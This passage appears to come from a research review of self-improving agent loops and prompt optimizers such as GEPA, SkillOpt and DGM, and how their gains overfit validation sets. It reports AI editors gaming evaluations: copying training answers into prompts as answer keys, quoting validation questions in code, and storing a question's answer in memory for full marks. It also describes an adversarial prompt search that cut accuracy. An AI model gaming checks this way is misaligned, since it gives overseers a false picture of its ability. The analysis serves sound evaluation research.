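| Harnesses | Average gap, in points (95% interval) | Transferable | Validation fit | Noise | Winners, validation | Winners, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
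| Hand-written | −0.2 (−1.1 to 0.8) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Outcomes only | 2.0 (1.1 to 3.0) | 54% | 31% | 16% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| With traces | 2.9 (2.1 to 4.0) | 35% | 51% | 14% | 71.0% | 66.3% |
| With video | 3.2 (2.2 to 4.2) | 30% | 56% | 14% | 71.1% | 65.7% |

A two-point lead on validation corresponded to a lead of about 1.1 points on new questions when the editor saw only outcomes, but 0.6 points when it saw everything. The noise share hardly changed, so the validation score was about as repeatable in every condition, but less of it reflected quality when the editor saw everything.

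Because the noise variance was about 1 squared point in each condition, the shares can be converted into rough absolute variances. From the condition where the editor saw the least to the one where it saw the most, the variance between harnesses due to fit roughly doubled, from about 1.9 to 4.0 squared points, while the variance due to true quality fell from about 3.4 to 2.1.

Lin and colleagues also prove that if true quality and noise stay the same, more variation in fit raises the winner's expected validation score and lowers its expected held-out score. This happens because a well-fitted harness more often beats a better one. The winners' average scores move in these directions, but by less than a point each.

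### How far the result can be trusted

The drop in transfer between the two extreme conditions is fairly solid. When Lin and colleagues resampled the runs, the transferable share was higher with outcomes only than with video in 98% of resamples. They also predicted each winner's held-out accuracy from a slope fitted on the other runs in its condition, with an average error of 0.34 points. Assuming full transfer would have overestimated held-out accuracy by 1.5 to 2.2 points. The order of neighboring conditions is less certain, because leaving out one split size can reverse it.

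The evidence that seeing more produces a worse final agent is weaker. The 95% intervals for the winners' held-out accuracy overlap, at 65.6% to 67.4% with outcomes only and 64.8% to 66.5% with video. The difference was 1.5 points with the smallest validation set, which implies an average of about half a point with the two larger ones.

Some held-out questions shared a video with a validation question, so Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison for the smallest validation set on the 588 held-out questions whose videos were new. They found a difference of 1.6 points (0.1 to 3.3). This interval accounts for the choice of videos but not for variation between runs, and each condition had only three runs, so the safer conclusion is that access to the questions did not help here and may have done some harm.

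This doesn't contradict the gain from full traces in the *Meta-Harness* text-classification experiment, which came from scores on the search tasks.

The advice against overfitting complicates the comparison between traces and video. If the advice worked, giving the editor the frames without it would have widened the gap by more than the 0.3 points in the table. The comparison between outcomes and traces is cleaner, but traces add the question text, the answer options and the record of the attempt all at once, so we can't tell which of them matters.

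Lin and colleagues scored only 281 of the roughly 2,300 evolved harnesses on held-out questions, mostly those with the best combinations of validation accuracy and frame count. The hand-written harnesses were not selected this way, so selection bias explains part of the contrast between them and the 2.0 points with outcomes only. The comparison between the three conditions is fairer because the harnesses in each were chosen by the same rule.

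The slope therefore comes from the leading harnesses, while the noise share comes from nearly all of them. In theory, choosing harnesses by validation score doesn't distort the slope. Choosing them partly by frame count could distort it, and the error would show up as validation fit.

The fit share probably also includes some inherited luck. A harness built from a lucky champion keeps most of the champion's answers, and therefore much of its luck. Because the loop selected the champion on its total score, this luck tends to be spread over both halves of the validation set, and the formula counts it as fit. Inherited luck could explain part of the 31% in the condition where the editor never saw a question. It is less likely to explain the rise to 56%, because all three conditions used the same selection rule.

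### Validation questions quoted in the code

The harness code contains more direct evidence that editors used the questions. Lin and colleagues searched it for five-word sequences that also appear in benchmark questions. Some matches are coincidences, but because the questions were split randomly, coincidental matches should fall on validation and held-out questions in proportion to the number of each.

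| Condition | Questions matched | From the validation set | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 50 | 26 | 27.1 |
| With traces | 233 | 168 | 108.3 |
| With video | 69 | 49 | 38.7 |

The excess in the two richer conditions was too large to be a coincidence. It was smaller with video than with traces, possibly because of the advice against overfitting.

Nearly all the quotations are in comments and descriptions that don't affect how the program runs. For example, one editor quoted the phrase "a white bowl containing potatoes" to record the case behind a design. Only 4 of the 168 validation questions quoted in the traces condition appeared in text that the program uses. The quotations themselves therefore can't have raised the scores, but they show that the editors designed mechanisms around individual questions. In the invoice example, the equivalent would be a general-looking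 rule for reading dates, with a comment that mentions the billing program.

### An early result in the editor's notes

The editor also reads its own notes. It starts each round in a new session, but a folder of its notes carries over. Lin and colleagues found that a single noisy result recorded in the notes could decide the course of a run.

Their main example comes from another benchmark, Video-MME, with 450 validation questions. The starting harnesses showed the solver 16 frames per question. In round 8 of one run, the editor tried 32 frames, and the new harness answered ten fewer questions correctly than the champion. The standard error of a verdict, in percentage points, is about

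100√d / n

where n is the number of questions and d is the number whose result changed. Here d was about 50, with roughly 20 answers fixed and 30 broken, so the standard error was 1.6 points and the loss was 2.2 points. A fair coin tossed 50 times would give a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The editor nevertheless wrote in its notes that frame count was "MINED OUT" and should not be proposed again. No later harness in that run used more than 16 frames.

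In another run with the same settings, a harness with 34 frames lost narrowly, by 12 questions. But a related harness with 18 frames won by 10, and the editor did not rule out the idea. That run's champion eventually used 25 to 30 frames and reached 67.3% on held-out questions, compared with 64.8% in the first run.

Six of 12 similar runs never went beyond about 16 frames. Their champions averaged 64.9% on held-out questions, against 67.6% for the other six. Extra frames probably explain only part of this difference, since Lin and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of frames adds about 0.65 points. The editors also tried other changes, which differed from run to run.

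The loop treated tiny differences as decisive. The editor built on a harness 69% of the time when it beat the champion by one question, but only 7% of the time when it lost by one. Yet 37% of the tested harnesses that failed to beat the champion on validation beat it on held-out questions. In the first ten rounds, only about 8% of the variation in verdicts reflected true differences. Champion inflation made the verdicts even less reliable.

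Lin and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how often a loop loses a useful idea after one trial:

P(lost) = Φ((ω − Δ) / σ) × (1 − ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and ρ is the chance that the editor returns to a rejected idea. For larger frame counts, the estimates are Δ = 0.65, ω = 1.01, σ = 1.65 and ρ = 0.076, which give a loss of 54%. Without champion inflation, it would be 32%. The observed result of 6 in 12 runs fits the model, but 12 runs are too few to rule out the lower figure. With the same estimates, reconsidering half of all rejected ideas would reduce the loss to 29%, and using four times as many validation questions would reduce it only to 40%.

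A lucky win can also keep an editor stuck on one idea. In the run where the editor gave up on extra frames, a harness that re-ranked the retrieved frames beat the champion by four questions in round 5. All 105 later harnesses were variations on re-ranking. Four of them became champion in turn, adding 2.4 points on validation but only 0.04 points on held-out questions.

Hiding the questions would not prevent this, because an editor that sees only outcomes still sees wins and losses. The LongVideoBench runs, most of them from the three-condition experiment, showed the same sharp difference between narrow wins and narrow losses. In their redesigned system, Lin and colleagues therefore also changed how the loop gathers early evidence.

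### Gaps in other loops

The 20-question stress test in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* shows how large the gap can become when a loop has few tasks and may store their answers. The solver answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and was scored on both its answers and the sentences it cited. Each change altered either which paragraphs the solver saw or its memory of earlier cases, and the loop accepted any change that raised the score on the questions it had learned from.

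The average validation score rose by 24.4 points, while the average test score rose by 5.1 points after the first round but had fallen to 2.2 points below its starting level by round 10.

One accepted change shows how this can happen. The solver had given the wrong answer to a question about a remix of a Lady Gaga song, so the editor stored the whole question in memory with its correct answer and sources. When the same question came up again, the solver received the stored answer and got full marks.

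The memory also lowered scores on other questions. A test question about a South Korean boy group's debut album retrieved it only because both that question and the stored one contained the word "album". Retrieving the memory changed which paragraphs the solver received, leaving out one it needed. The solver still gave the right answer but cited the wrong evidence, and its score on that question fell from 1 to 0. Across the test set, this single change lowered the average from 54.6% to 48.0%, with 13 questions getting worse and none improving.

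The video loop's automatic check was designed to block stored answers of this kind, which is probably one reason its gaps were so much smaller. The loop also had at least 22 times as many validation questions. The stress test had no condition in which the editor saw less, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from reading the questions and how much from selecting on only 20 of them.

*EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *Meta-Harness*) reports a milder case with simulated robots that navigate rooms or move objects. The editor read complete traces from half of the tasks, the search tasks, over ten rounds, and the loop kept a change only if it raised the success rate on those tasks. For the larger of two solvers, success at moving objects rose from 23.9% to 44.2% on the search tasks and from 26.4% to 39.4% on the held-out half. The held-out gain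 was smaller than the search gain in three of the four combinations of solver and task type.

Those held-out gains are somewhat inflated because each score is the best that any round reached on the held-out tasks. A developer who picked a harness by its search score could have ended up with a worse one. In several runs, the search score held steady or kept rising in later rounds while the held-out score leveled off or fell. The editor found changes that help on new tasks, but the search score was a poor guide to when to stop.

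Optimistic scores also appear when the editor can't read the selection tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) compares language models as editors on four sets of agent tasks, each split into development, validation and test tasks. The editor can read traces from the development tasks, but it gets only an overall score on the validation tasks and nothing from the test tasks. In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search.

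If the validation and test tasks were equally hard and selection had no effect, this should happen in about half of the runs, but it happened in 71%. Selection bias is a natural explanation, since the validation sets had only 36 to 98 tasks and editors could also test on parts of them. But every run on a given benchmark used the same split, so one unusually easy validation set would shift all the runs on that benchmark in the same direction. Ursekar and colleagues therefore conclude only that the best visible score is optimistic.

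They also found that editors which spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation output tended to achieve smaller gains. The correlation ranged from −0.42 to −0.75 across the four benchmarks. Struggling editors may have read more, so this doesn't show that reading did harm. Most editors relied on the scores of individual development tasks, and they requested a full trace in only 7 of 180 runs.

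## How reflective prompt optimizers learn from failures and overfit to them

A reflective prompt optimizer changes only the solver's written instructions. It gives an editor some failures and has it diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. In GEPA, the editor is given full training examples but no validation examples. Validation results still influence which prompts it is given to rewrite.

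### One round of GEPA

GEPA starts with a pool that contains a single prompt, often only one line long. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the system in *GEPA*, describe a round that works as follows:

1. GEPA draws a parent prompt from the pool.
2. The solver attempts a few randomly drawn training examples with this prompt (three in their experiments).
3. A feedback function scores each attempt and adds written comments, such as compiler errors or a list of the documents that a search missed.
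4. The editor reads the parent prompt, the traces, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt.
5. The solver repeats the same examples with the new prompt. GEPA discards the prompt unless the score improves.
6. The solver runs a surviving prompt on every validation example, and GEPA adds the prompt to the pool along with each result.

A prompt that reaches step 6 joins the pool even if its validation average is lower than its parent's. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average. If a system has several prompts, GEPA rewrites them in turn, and an optional step called Merge combines prompts from different branches of the search.

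The draw in step 1 uses the results on individual examples instead of the average. Suppose the pool contains three prompts and there are four validation examples, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (starting prompt) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
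| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 25% |

B does at least as well as A on every example and better on two, so B *dominates* A, and GEPA leaves A out of the draw. B and C form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of prompts that no other prompt dominates. GEPA weights each by the number of examples on which it has the best score, which is three for B and one for C. A and C have the same average score, but C stays in the draw because it beats B on one example.

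This rule keeps the search from getting stuck on one good prompt. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B. GEPA's average test score was 61.3% with the rule and 54.9% when it always rewrote the prompt with the best average score.

### How the examples reach the prompt

A reflective optimizer can overfit by copying details from training examples into the prompt. GEPA's standard request is for the editor to find every "niche and domain specific" fact in the examples and add it to the prompt, because the solver may not have that information later. This helps if the solver needs to know, for instance, how a company formats its invoices, but the editor may also copy facts that matter for only one example. DGM gives o1 almost the opposite instruction.

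Validation examples influence later prompts only through their results. Suppose example 4 in the table is the invoice task, and C contains the line "In billing programs, read dates day first", which the editor wrote after a training task from the same program. The editor has never seen example 4, but C's pass on it keeps C eligible to be drawn, so later prompts can inherit the line. A lucky pass would also keep a prompt with a useless line eligible.

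This second route carries little information, because the editor receives the chosen parent but not the scores behind the choice. A choice among ten prompts can carry at most log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, while the list of fixed and broken tasks that VERSE returns can carry more than 50 nats.

The separation works only if the two sets are different, but GEPA also runs when they are identical. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately used identical sets when they had GEPA write fast programs for particular chips. The user needs good programs only for those tasks, so overfitting is harmless, as it was for FunSearch's cap sets. If a prompt is meant for new tasks, however, using identical sets would let a copied answer raise the validation score directly. Anyone using GEPA to optimize such a prompt should check which examples the software scores as validation data.

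The test in step 5 is a weak filter because it uses the same examples that prompted the rewrite, and many rewrites that fix those failures don't help more broadly. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 458 rewrites that had passed the test in searches on mathematics and instruction following. On the full validation set, 233 did better than their parents, 54 did equally well and 171 did worse. The size of the improvement on the three examples barely correlated with the change on the validation set (0.076). This is partly because all 458 had already improved on the three examples, which limited the variation in that measure, and because the validation scores were noisy.

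### SkillOpt's smaller edits

SkillOpt edits a *skill*, a document the solver reads along with its prompt. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) compare it with GEPA in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. In their setup, the solver attempts 15 training examples per step, and the editor proposes up to four additions, deletions or replacements. SkillOpt scores the edited skill on a separate selection set and keeps the edits only if the score exceeds the best so far. It also records rejected edits so the editor is less likely to propose them again.

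Small edits limit how much one step can break. This matters because most of the damage in He's experiments came from rewriting a line about output format. SkillOpt's acceptance rule is also stricter than GEPA's rule for joining the pool. But the selection set is "held-out" only in that the editor doesn't read it. SkillOpt tests every proposal on the same questions, 20 times in each of Giummarra and colleagues' runs, and accepts any improvement, however small.

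### What ends up in the prompts

Giummarra and colleagues print the prompts and skills from most of their searches. The solvers were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, both reasoning models, and the editor was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks came from HotpotQA and MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

GEPA's HotpotQA prompt for DeepSeek contains several copied answers, including "Bay of Fundy", "Usher" and "Crystal Dynamics". The prompt presents them as examples of the right format, but it also gives the steps that lead to some of them. On MATH-500, separate searches for the two solvers copied the same vector, (1/5, −18/5), into their prompts. SkillOpt's mathematics skill for DeepSeek includes an identity about the corners of a regular octahedron, which Giummarra and colleagues trace to a particular training problem.

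Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* that SkillOpt's instructions forbid such task-specific values. As with DGM, the instruction did not prevent them.

Copied text can be a problem even if it doesn't affect the score. One of Agrawal and colleagues' tasks is to remove private details from a user's request before an outside model sees it. A prompt that GEPA wrote for this task gives a person's full name as an example, apparently taken from a training request.

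Editors also turn single cases into rules. One HotpotQA passage gives a population as "8,211 at the 2010 census", and in at least one example the reference answer seems to have included the whole phrase. SkillOpt's skill for DeepSeek contains a rule to include qualifiers like "at the 2010 census" whenever the passage attaches them to a number. HotpotQA's scorer measures word overlap with a reference answer (the F1 score), so unnecessary words lower the score. With this skill, the score on 500 new questions fell from 81.5% to 75.3%, and the share of answers in an acceptable format fell from 97.2% to 86.8%. The rule may not explain the whole drop, since GEPA's longer prompt also contains it and the score with that prompt fell by only 0.6 points.

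Output format is a vulnerability because a small change to it can affect every answer. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing GEPA's goal so that it searched for prompts that lowered accuracy. It found one that scatters trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins around the format instruction. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, this prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the instruction instead of an answer. The search had used only problems from earlier competitions, so harmful edits, like helpful ones, can carry over to new problems.

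### Search gains and test gains

The table compares the two optimizers' gains during the search with their gains on new questions, in percentage points. The searches used 150 training examples and 100 validation examples (50 for SkillOpt on MATH-500). The tests used 500 questions from HotpotQA and 250 from MATH-500.

| Task | Solver | Optimizer | Gain in the search | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
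| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | GEPA | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | SkillOpt | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | GEPA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | SkillOpt | +15.6 | −3.2 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek | GEPA | +6.0 | +5.6 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen | GEPA | +5.1 | +7.6 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen | SkillOpt | +6.0 | +3.6 |

In GEPA's rows, the two columns aren't exactly comparable because the search gains are based on a score that also rewards correct format and completed calls. The zeros for Qwen mean that GEPA returned the starting prompt.

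SkillOpt and GEPA each recorded a 6.0-point gain for DeepSeek on MATH-500, but only GEPA's carried over. SkillOpt tested 20 proposals on 50 questions, while GEPA scored only three rewrites on 100. Giummarra and colleagues simulated how large the best gain would look if none of the proposals or rewrites helped. For SkillOpt, the median was 6.2 points, so its actual gain was about what luck alone would produce. For GEPA, the median was 1.9 points, and 95% of the simulated gains were below 4.9.

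A harmful edit can also pass by chance. The standard error of a comparison in DeepSeek's HotpotQA search was about 3.2 points, so an edit that truly lowers the score by 6.2 points would show a gain of 0.8 points or more about 1.5% of the time. If all 20 proposals were that harmful and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be about 26%.

Qwen's 15.6-point gain on HotpotQA probably has another explanation. The starting skill scored only 62.0% on the 100 selection questions, while the baseline prompt scored 82.2% on the test questions, a difference too large for chance. The accepted skill includes instructions to respond immediately and never return an empty answer, which suggests that the solver often failed to answer during the search. On the test questions, at most 6% of the baseline's answers were empty. Much of the gain may therefore have come from fixing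 a problem that was rare on the test questions.

GEPA's gains on MATH-500 came from a different kind of repair, and Giummarra and colleagues found no case where it had demonstrably corrected the mathematics. With DeepSeek, the new prompt turned 18 wrong answers into right ones and 4 right ones into wrong ones. In 12 of the 18 cases, the solver had used up its token limit with the old prompt without giving an answer. In the other 6, it had given an equivalent answer in a form that the scorer rejected. The improvement carries over to new problems with the same scorer and token limit, but it would be smaller if the answers were graded by a human who accepts "106" for "106°".

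The same procedure can also give quite different results from one run to the next. In an earlier run with Qwen, SkillOpt lost only 0.3 points on HotpotQA instead of 3.2. Many calls on MATH-500 failed in that run, but this didn't affect the HotpotQA scores for the baseline or SkillOpt.

### An answer key that earned nothing

Lumer and colleagues found the most extreme copying. They used GEPA to improve the prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of articles and writes a report with citations. They optimized the prompts on 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks and tested them on 500, with no topic shared between sets. The reward, from 0 to 1, was zero if the report gave the wrong answer. Otherwise, it measured whether the links worked and whether the sources supported the claims.

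The editor created sections such as "Known Benchmark Facts", which pair training questions with their answers and sources. These sections made up 52% and 39% of the two winning prompts. The validation reward rose by 0.202 and the test reward by 0.079.

Selection bias probably explains most of this difference. The change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 between tasks, so an average over 24 tasks had a standard error of about 0.065. If the six rewritten prompts had been equally good and their errors independent, the one with the highest validation average would have looked about 0.08 better than it was. In three complete runs of the search, the validation gain exceeded the test gain by 0.123, 0.160 and 0.034. The copied answers can't explain the difference, because the validation tasks were about other topics.

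The copied answers don't seem to have helped on the training questions either. The winning prompts raised the reward on those questions by 0.090, about as much as on new topics, and Lumer and colleagues conclude that the answer key did not increase the reward. With only 24 questions, the 95% interval for the gain runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.22, so the comparison alone can't rule out a large effect. Their conclusion has stronger support from the starting prompts, which already got 92% of these answers right and so left the key little to add.

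That makes the result specific to this task. In the HotpotQA stress test described earlier, a stored answer did earn full marks. An answer key helps much more when the solver couldn't otherwise find the answer and the score depends mostly on that answer.

The other half of the prompts contained general advice, such as giving the answer first, attaching one claim to each citation, and checking that the cited page supports the claim. In a test on 100 tasks, removing the copied material reduced the gain from 0.083 to 0.047. The difference could be noise (95% interval −0.021 to 0.096), so the test doesn't show whether removing the material lowers the score. The test gain itself is well established, at 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112 in the three runs, and each 95% interval excluded zero.

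The written feedback seems to have mattered. The average change on 120 new tasks was +0.075 when Lumer and colleagues gave the editor a breakdown by type of citation error, and −0.021 when they gave it a single overall score. They ran each version only twice, so the negative sign could be chance. But the contrast makes sense, because a low overall score doesn't distinguish dead links from irrelevant sources, and each of the useful rules addressed one such problem.

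### A large drop with 30 examples

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much worse outcome. GPT-4o-mini was given multi-step arithmetic problems, 30 for the prompt search and 50 for the test. The starting prompt scored 62.4% on the test, while the prompts from five GEPA runs averaged 34.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points. A prompt written for mathematics scored 70.0% without any optimization.

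Singh attributes the collapse to clusters of similar failures, which can dominate what the editor reads when there are so few examples and push the prompt toward a narrow strategy. But a small training set doesn't always cause a collapse. On logic puzzles with the same number of examples, GEPA matched the starting prompt's score of 79.2%.

The arithmetic figures don't look like ordinary overfitting, which would produce a high training score and a low test score. In one run, training accuracy after the first round was 36.7%, about the same as the average test score. The starting prompt's test score of 62.4% is odd, because Singh elsewhere puts its training accuracy at 33.3%, and chance would rarely produce a 29-point difference between sets of 30 and 50 questions. Either the training questions were much harder or Singh scored the two sets differently. If the scoring differed, much of the drop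 from 62.4% may not be real.

Singh also used a new implementation of GEPA. The original keeps the starting prompt in its pool and can return it, as it did for Qwen on HotpotQA. MAGE, Singh's own optimizer, begins with an empty pool. If Singh's version of GEPA does too, it can't fall back on the starting prompt. The result is a good reason to compare every optimized prompt with the starting prompt on new tasks, but it's weak evidence about how much the original GEPA overfits.

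### Choosing which failures to show

If a cluster of similar failures can mislead the editor, the choice of examples should matter. AdaGEPA looks for a weakness in the parent prompt's earlier results, such as poor tracking of what a customer asked for in a dialogue. It then replaces at most one of GEPA's three randomly chosen training examples with one that targets that weakness.

Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that reviewed 90 self-improvement studies) first tried choosing all three examples based on past failures and task coverage. On dialogues, this gave better prompts early in the search, but then progress stalled while ordinary GEPA kept improving. A possible reason is that three examples of the same weakness don't show the editor what else the new prompt might break.

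Three studies compared AdaGEPA with GEPA on customer-service dialogues. The table gives AdaGEPA's lead on new dialogues, in percentage points. A prediction counts as correct only if it captures every detail of the customer's request so far.

| Study | Runs | Known services, half budget | Known services, full budget | New services, half budget | New services, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
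| First | 5 | +8.9 | +8.3 | +6.0 | +3.5 |
| Second | 5 | +4.0 | +1.5 | +5.7 | +0.8 |
| Third | 10 | +5.6 | +2.2 | +2.0 | −0.4 |

The first study's result seems to have been luck, and the third study is more reliable because it had twice as many runs. Its results suggest that choosing one example well helps GEPA find good prompts sooner, but that most of the lead disappears once ordinary GEPA has run long enough to encounter similar examples. Replacing one example at random didn't help in the third study.

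### Instructions and worked examples

Some optimizers put solved examples in the prompt, either alone or alongside instructions. Agrawal and colleagues argue that GEPA's instructions generalize better than examples do. In their plots, GEPA has a smaller generalization gap than MIPROv2, which optimizes instructions and examples together. GEPA's prompts are also up to 9.2 times shorter. Earlier research found the opposite about generalization, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest the results differ because newer models follow instructions better.

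Their chart compares two complete optimizers, though, so it can't isolate the effect of the examples. The gap also includes selection bias, which depends on how many prompts each optimizer tried. They also ran MIPROv2 without examples, which allows a closer comparison. With GPT-4.1 mini, it averaged 57.1% on the six test sets without examples and 58.7% with them. Examples helped on three tasks, including by 20 points on HotpotQA, and hurt on the other three. GEPA reached 65.2%, also without a separate set of solved examples, so most of its advantage must come from how it finds instructions.

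The distinction is blurry in practice. GEPA's HotpotQA prompts contain questions and answers from the training data, and nearly half of the text in Lumer and colleagues' winning prompts was effectively a list of solved examples. GEPA's prompts can also be long. On MATH-500 with Qwen, the average input grew from about 163 tokens to 1,414.

Many of the instructions also work on a different model, which is better evidence for them. When Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to optimize prompts for Qwen3 8B and then ran them unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini, the average test score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 mini itself. Most of what GEPA learned was therefore about the tasks rather than specific to one model.

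### When the gains carry over

The table shows GEPA's results on new tasks. Scores are percentages, except in the row for cited reports, which gives the average reward multiplied by 100.

| Source | Task and solver | Training / validation / test examples | Starting prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | HotpotQA with document search, GPT-4.1 mini | 150 / 300 / 300 | 38.0 | 69.0 |
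| Agrawal and colleagues | Instructions with new types of constraint, Qwen3 8B, with Merge | 150 / 300 / 294 | 36.9 | 28.2 |
| Lumer and colleagues | Cited reports, GPT-5.4 | 24 / 24 / 500 | 70.2 | 78.1 |
| Giummarra and colleagues | MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 150 / 100 / 250 | 85.2 | 90.8 |
| Giummarra and colleagues | HotpotQA with passages provided, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 150 / 100 / 500 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
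| Singh | Arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini | 30 for the whole search / 50 | 62.4 | 34.0 |
| Singh | Logic puzzles, GPT-4o-mini | 30 for the whole search / 50 | 79.2 | 79.2 |

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) reports a larger success. They gave GEPA 2,189 training notes and 574 validation notes, and GPT-5's accuracy at detecting errors in 925 new notes rose from 66.9% to 78.5%. Some of the new notes came from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training or validation notes, and accuracy rose more on those (15.3 points) than on the others (9.6 points).

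The number of examples alone doesn't explain why some searches succeed and others fail, since Lumer and colleagues succeeded in all three runs with 48 tasks. Their small validation set mostly inflated the reported score, and GEPA still found a better prompt. Extra training examples have limited value because the editor reads only a few at a time. Agrawal and colleagues' searches needed between 79 and 737 attempts at training examples to reach their best prompt. Extra validation examples help in every search by reducing selection bias.

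It seems to matter more whether many failures have the same cause. On MATH-500, a prompt could fix unfinished and badly formatted answers all at once. In the cited reports, the same few citation errors kept recurring. Similarly, the large gains in He's results came from removing a planted rule that had caused many failures.

Prompt optimization also requires *headroom*, which Giummarra and colleagues define as the difference between the best score that any prompt could reach and the starting prompt's score. Headroom explains why HotpotQA is both the largest success and a failure in the table. Agrawal and colleagues' solver had to find the relevant documents itself, and its one-line prompt contained no advice on how to search. DeepSeek received the relevant passages and already scored 81.5% with a minimal prompt. In a pilot that started from a carefully written prompt, neither GEPA nor SkillOpt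 found any improvement.

A low starting score doesn't guarantee that prompt optimization can improve it. Myles and colleagues also optimized prompts for Qwen models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which started only slightly better than guessing on the medical notes. One stayed at 51% and the other fell from 54% to 52%, probably because the models lacked the medical knowledge or couldn't apply the instructions.

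Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, and they are probably connected. Once a prompt handles the common causes of failure, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from ambiguous questions or odd reference answers. An editor that keeps deriving rules from these failures is more likely to add ones like the 2010 census rule.

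## Which tasks select an agent and which report its score

The prompt experiments above used separate test sets, so it was possible to see which gains held up on new examples. But many of the best-known results for agents that rewrite their own code come from the same tasks that were used to find failures and choose which agents to keep.

In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), from 2024, a fixed editor writes new agents, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to design the next ones. ADAS searched on validation questions and reported scores on separate test questions. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) introduced SICA, a single agent that solves the tasks and rewrites its own code. Its reported scores come from the same tasks that guided the search, as do the main results for DGM and two of its successors, the Huxley–Gödel Machine (HGM)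 and MGM.

The table compares these systems with Meta-Harness and VERSE. It also includes an experiment from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different group from VERSE's. They ran AHE, one of the optimizers VERSE can extend, on separate parts of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| System | Editor reads | Tasks that select | Tasks that report | Overlap |
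|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Earlier agents and their scores | Validation questions | Test questions | None |
| SICA | Results of earlier versions | 50 from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from LiveCodeBench, two synthetic sets | The same | Complete |
| DGM on SWE-bench | Proposal based on one failed task | 60, or 200 for the strongest agents | The same | Complete |
| DGM on Polyglot | Proposal based on one failed task | 10, then 50 | The same 50; also all 225 | Complete; partial |
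| HGM | One failed trace | 60 from SWE-bench Verified | The same 60; also SWE-bench Lite (300) | Complete; possibly some |
| MGM | One or two traces | 60 per benchmark | The same 60; also all of Polyglot and parts of two other benchmarks | Complete; partial; none |
| Meta-Harness, text | All code, scores and traces from the search | Search sets from 3 datasets | Test sets from the same 3; also 9 other datasets | None |
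| Meta-Harness, mathematics | The same | 250 | 200 | None |
| Meta-Harness, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The same | 89 | The same 89 | Complete |
| AHE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Reports on 45 training tasks | 10 | 34 | None |
| VERSE | Traces of 110 training tasks and a summary of validation results | 50 | 108; also 107 newer tasks | None |

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score on its SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%. SICA's other task sets provide only a weak check on this rise, partly because Robeyns and colleagues built the file-editing tasks from the same repositories that SWE-bench uses. In the ninth iteration, the agent wrote a tool that finds functions and classes by parsing the code. Robeyns and colleagues remark that the agent was perhaps exploiting the benchmarks' heavy use of Python. Such a tool could help a Python programmer but not a Java programmer,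 so whether it counts as overfitting depends on what the agent is for.

### DGM's score on SWE-bench

DGM's best-known result is a rise from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified. DGM runs an agent on 200 tasks only if the agent solves more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. The best agent's 50.0% presumably comes from 200 tasks. The starting agent's score was below the 40% cutoff, so its 20.0% may come from only 60 tasks.

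None of the 200 tasks is used only for reporting, because DGM also uses the results to choose parents and failures to diagnose. The 140 extra tasks probably influenced these choices less than the first 60, because few agents ran them, but Zhang and colleagues give one score for all 200.

The 200 tasks don't seem unusually easy, since OpenHands, a coding agent built by people, scored 51.0% on them and 53.0% on the full benchmark of 500. But they come from only three projects, with 153 issues from Django, 25 from Sphinx and 22 from Astropy in the published task lists. The first 60 come only from Django and Sphinx. *UTBoost* (2025) notes that SWE-bench, the larger collection behind SWE-bench Verified, covers 12 projects. The remaining tasks run in alphabetical order from Astropy into Django, so they were apparently taken in list order rather than sampled at random. An agent could learn habits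 that suit Django, such as how to run its tests, and keep much of the benefit on all 200 tasks.

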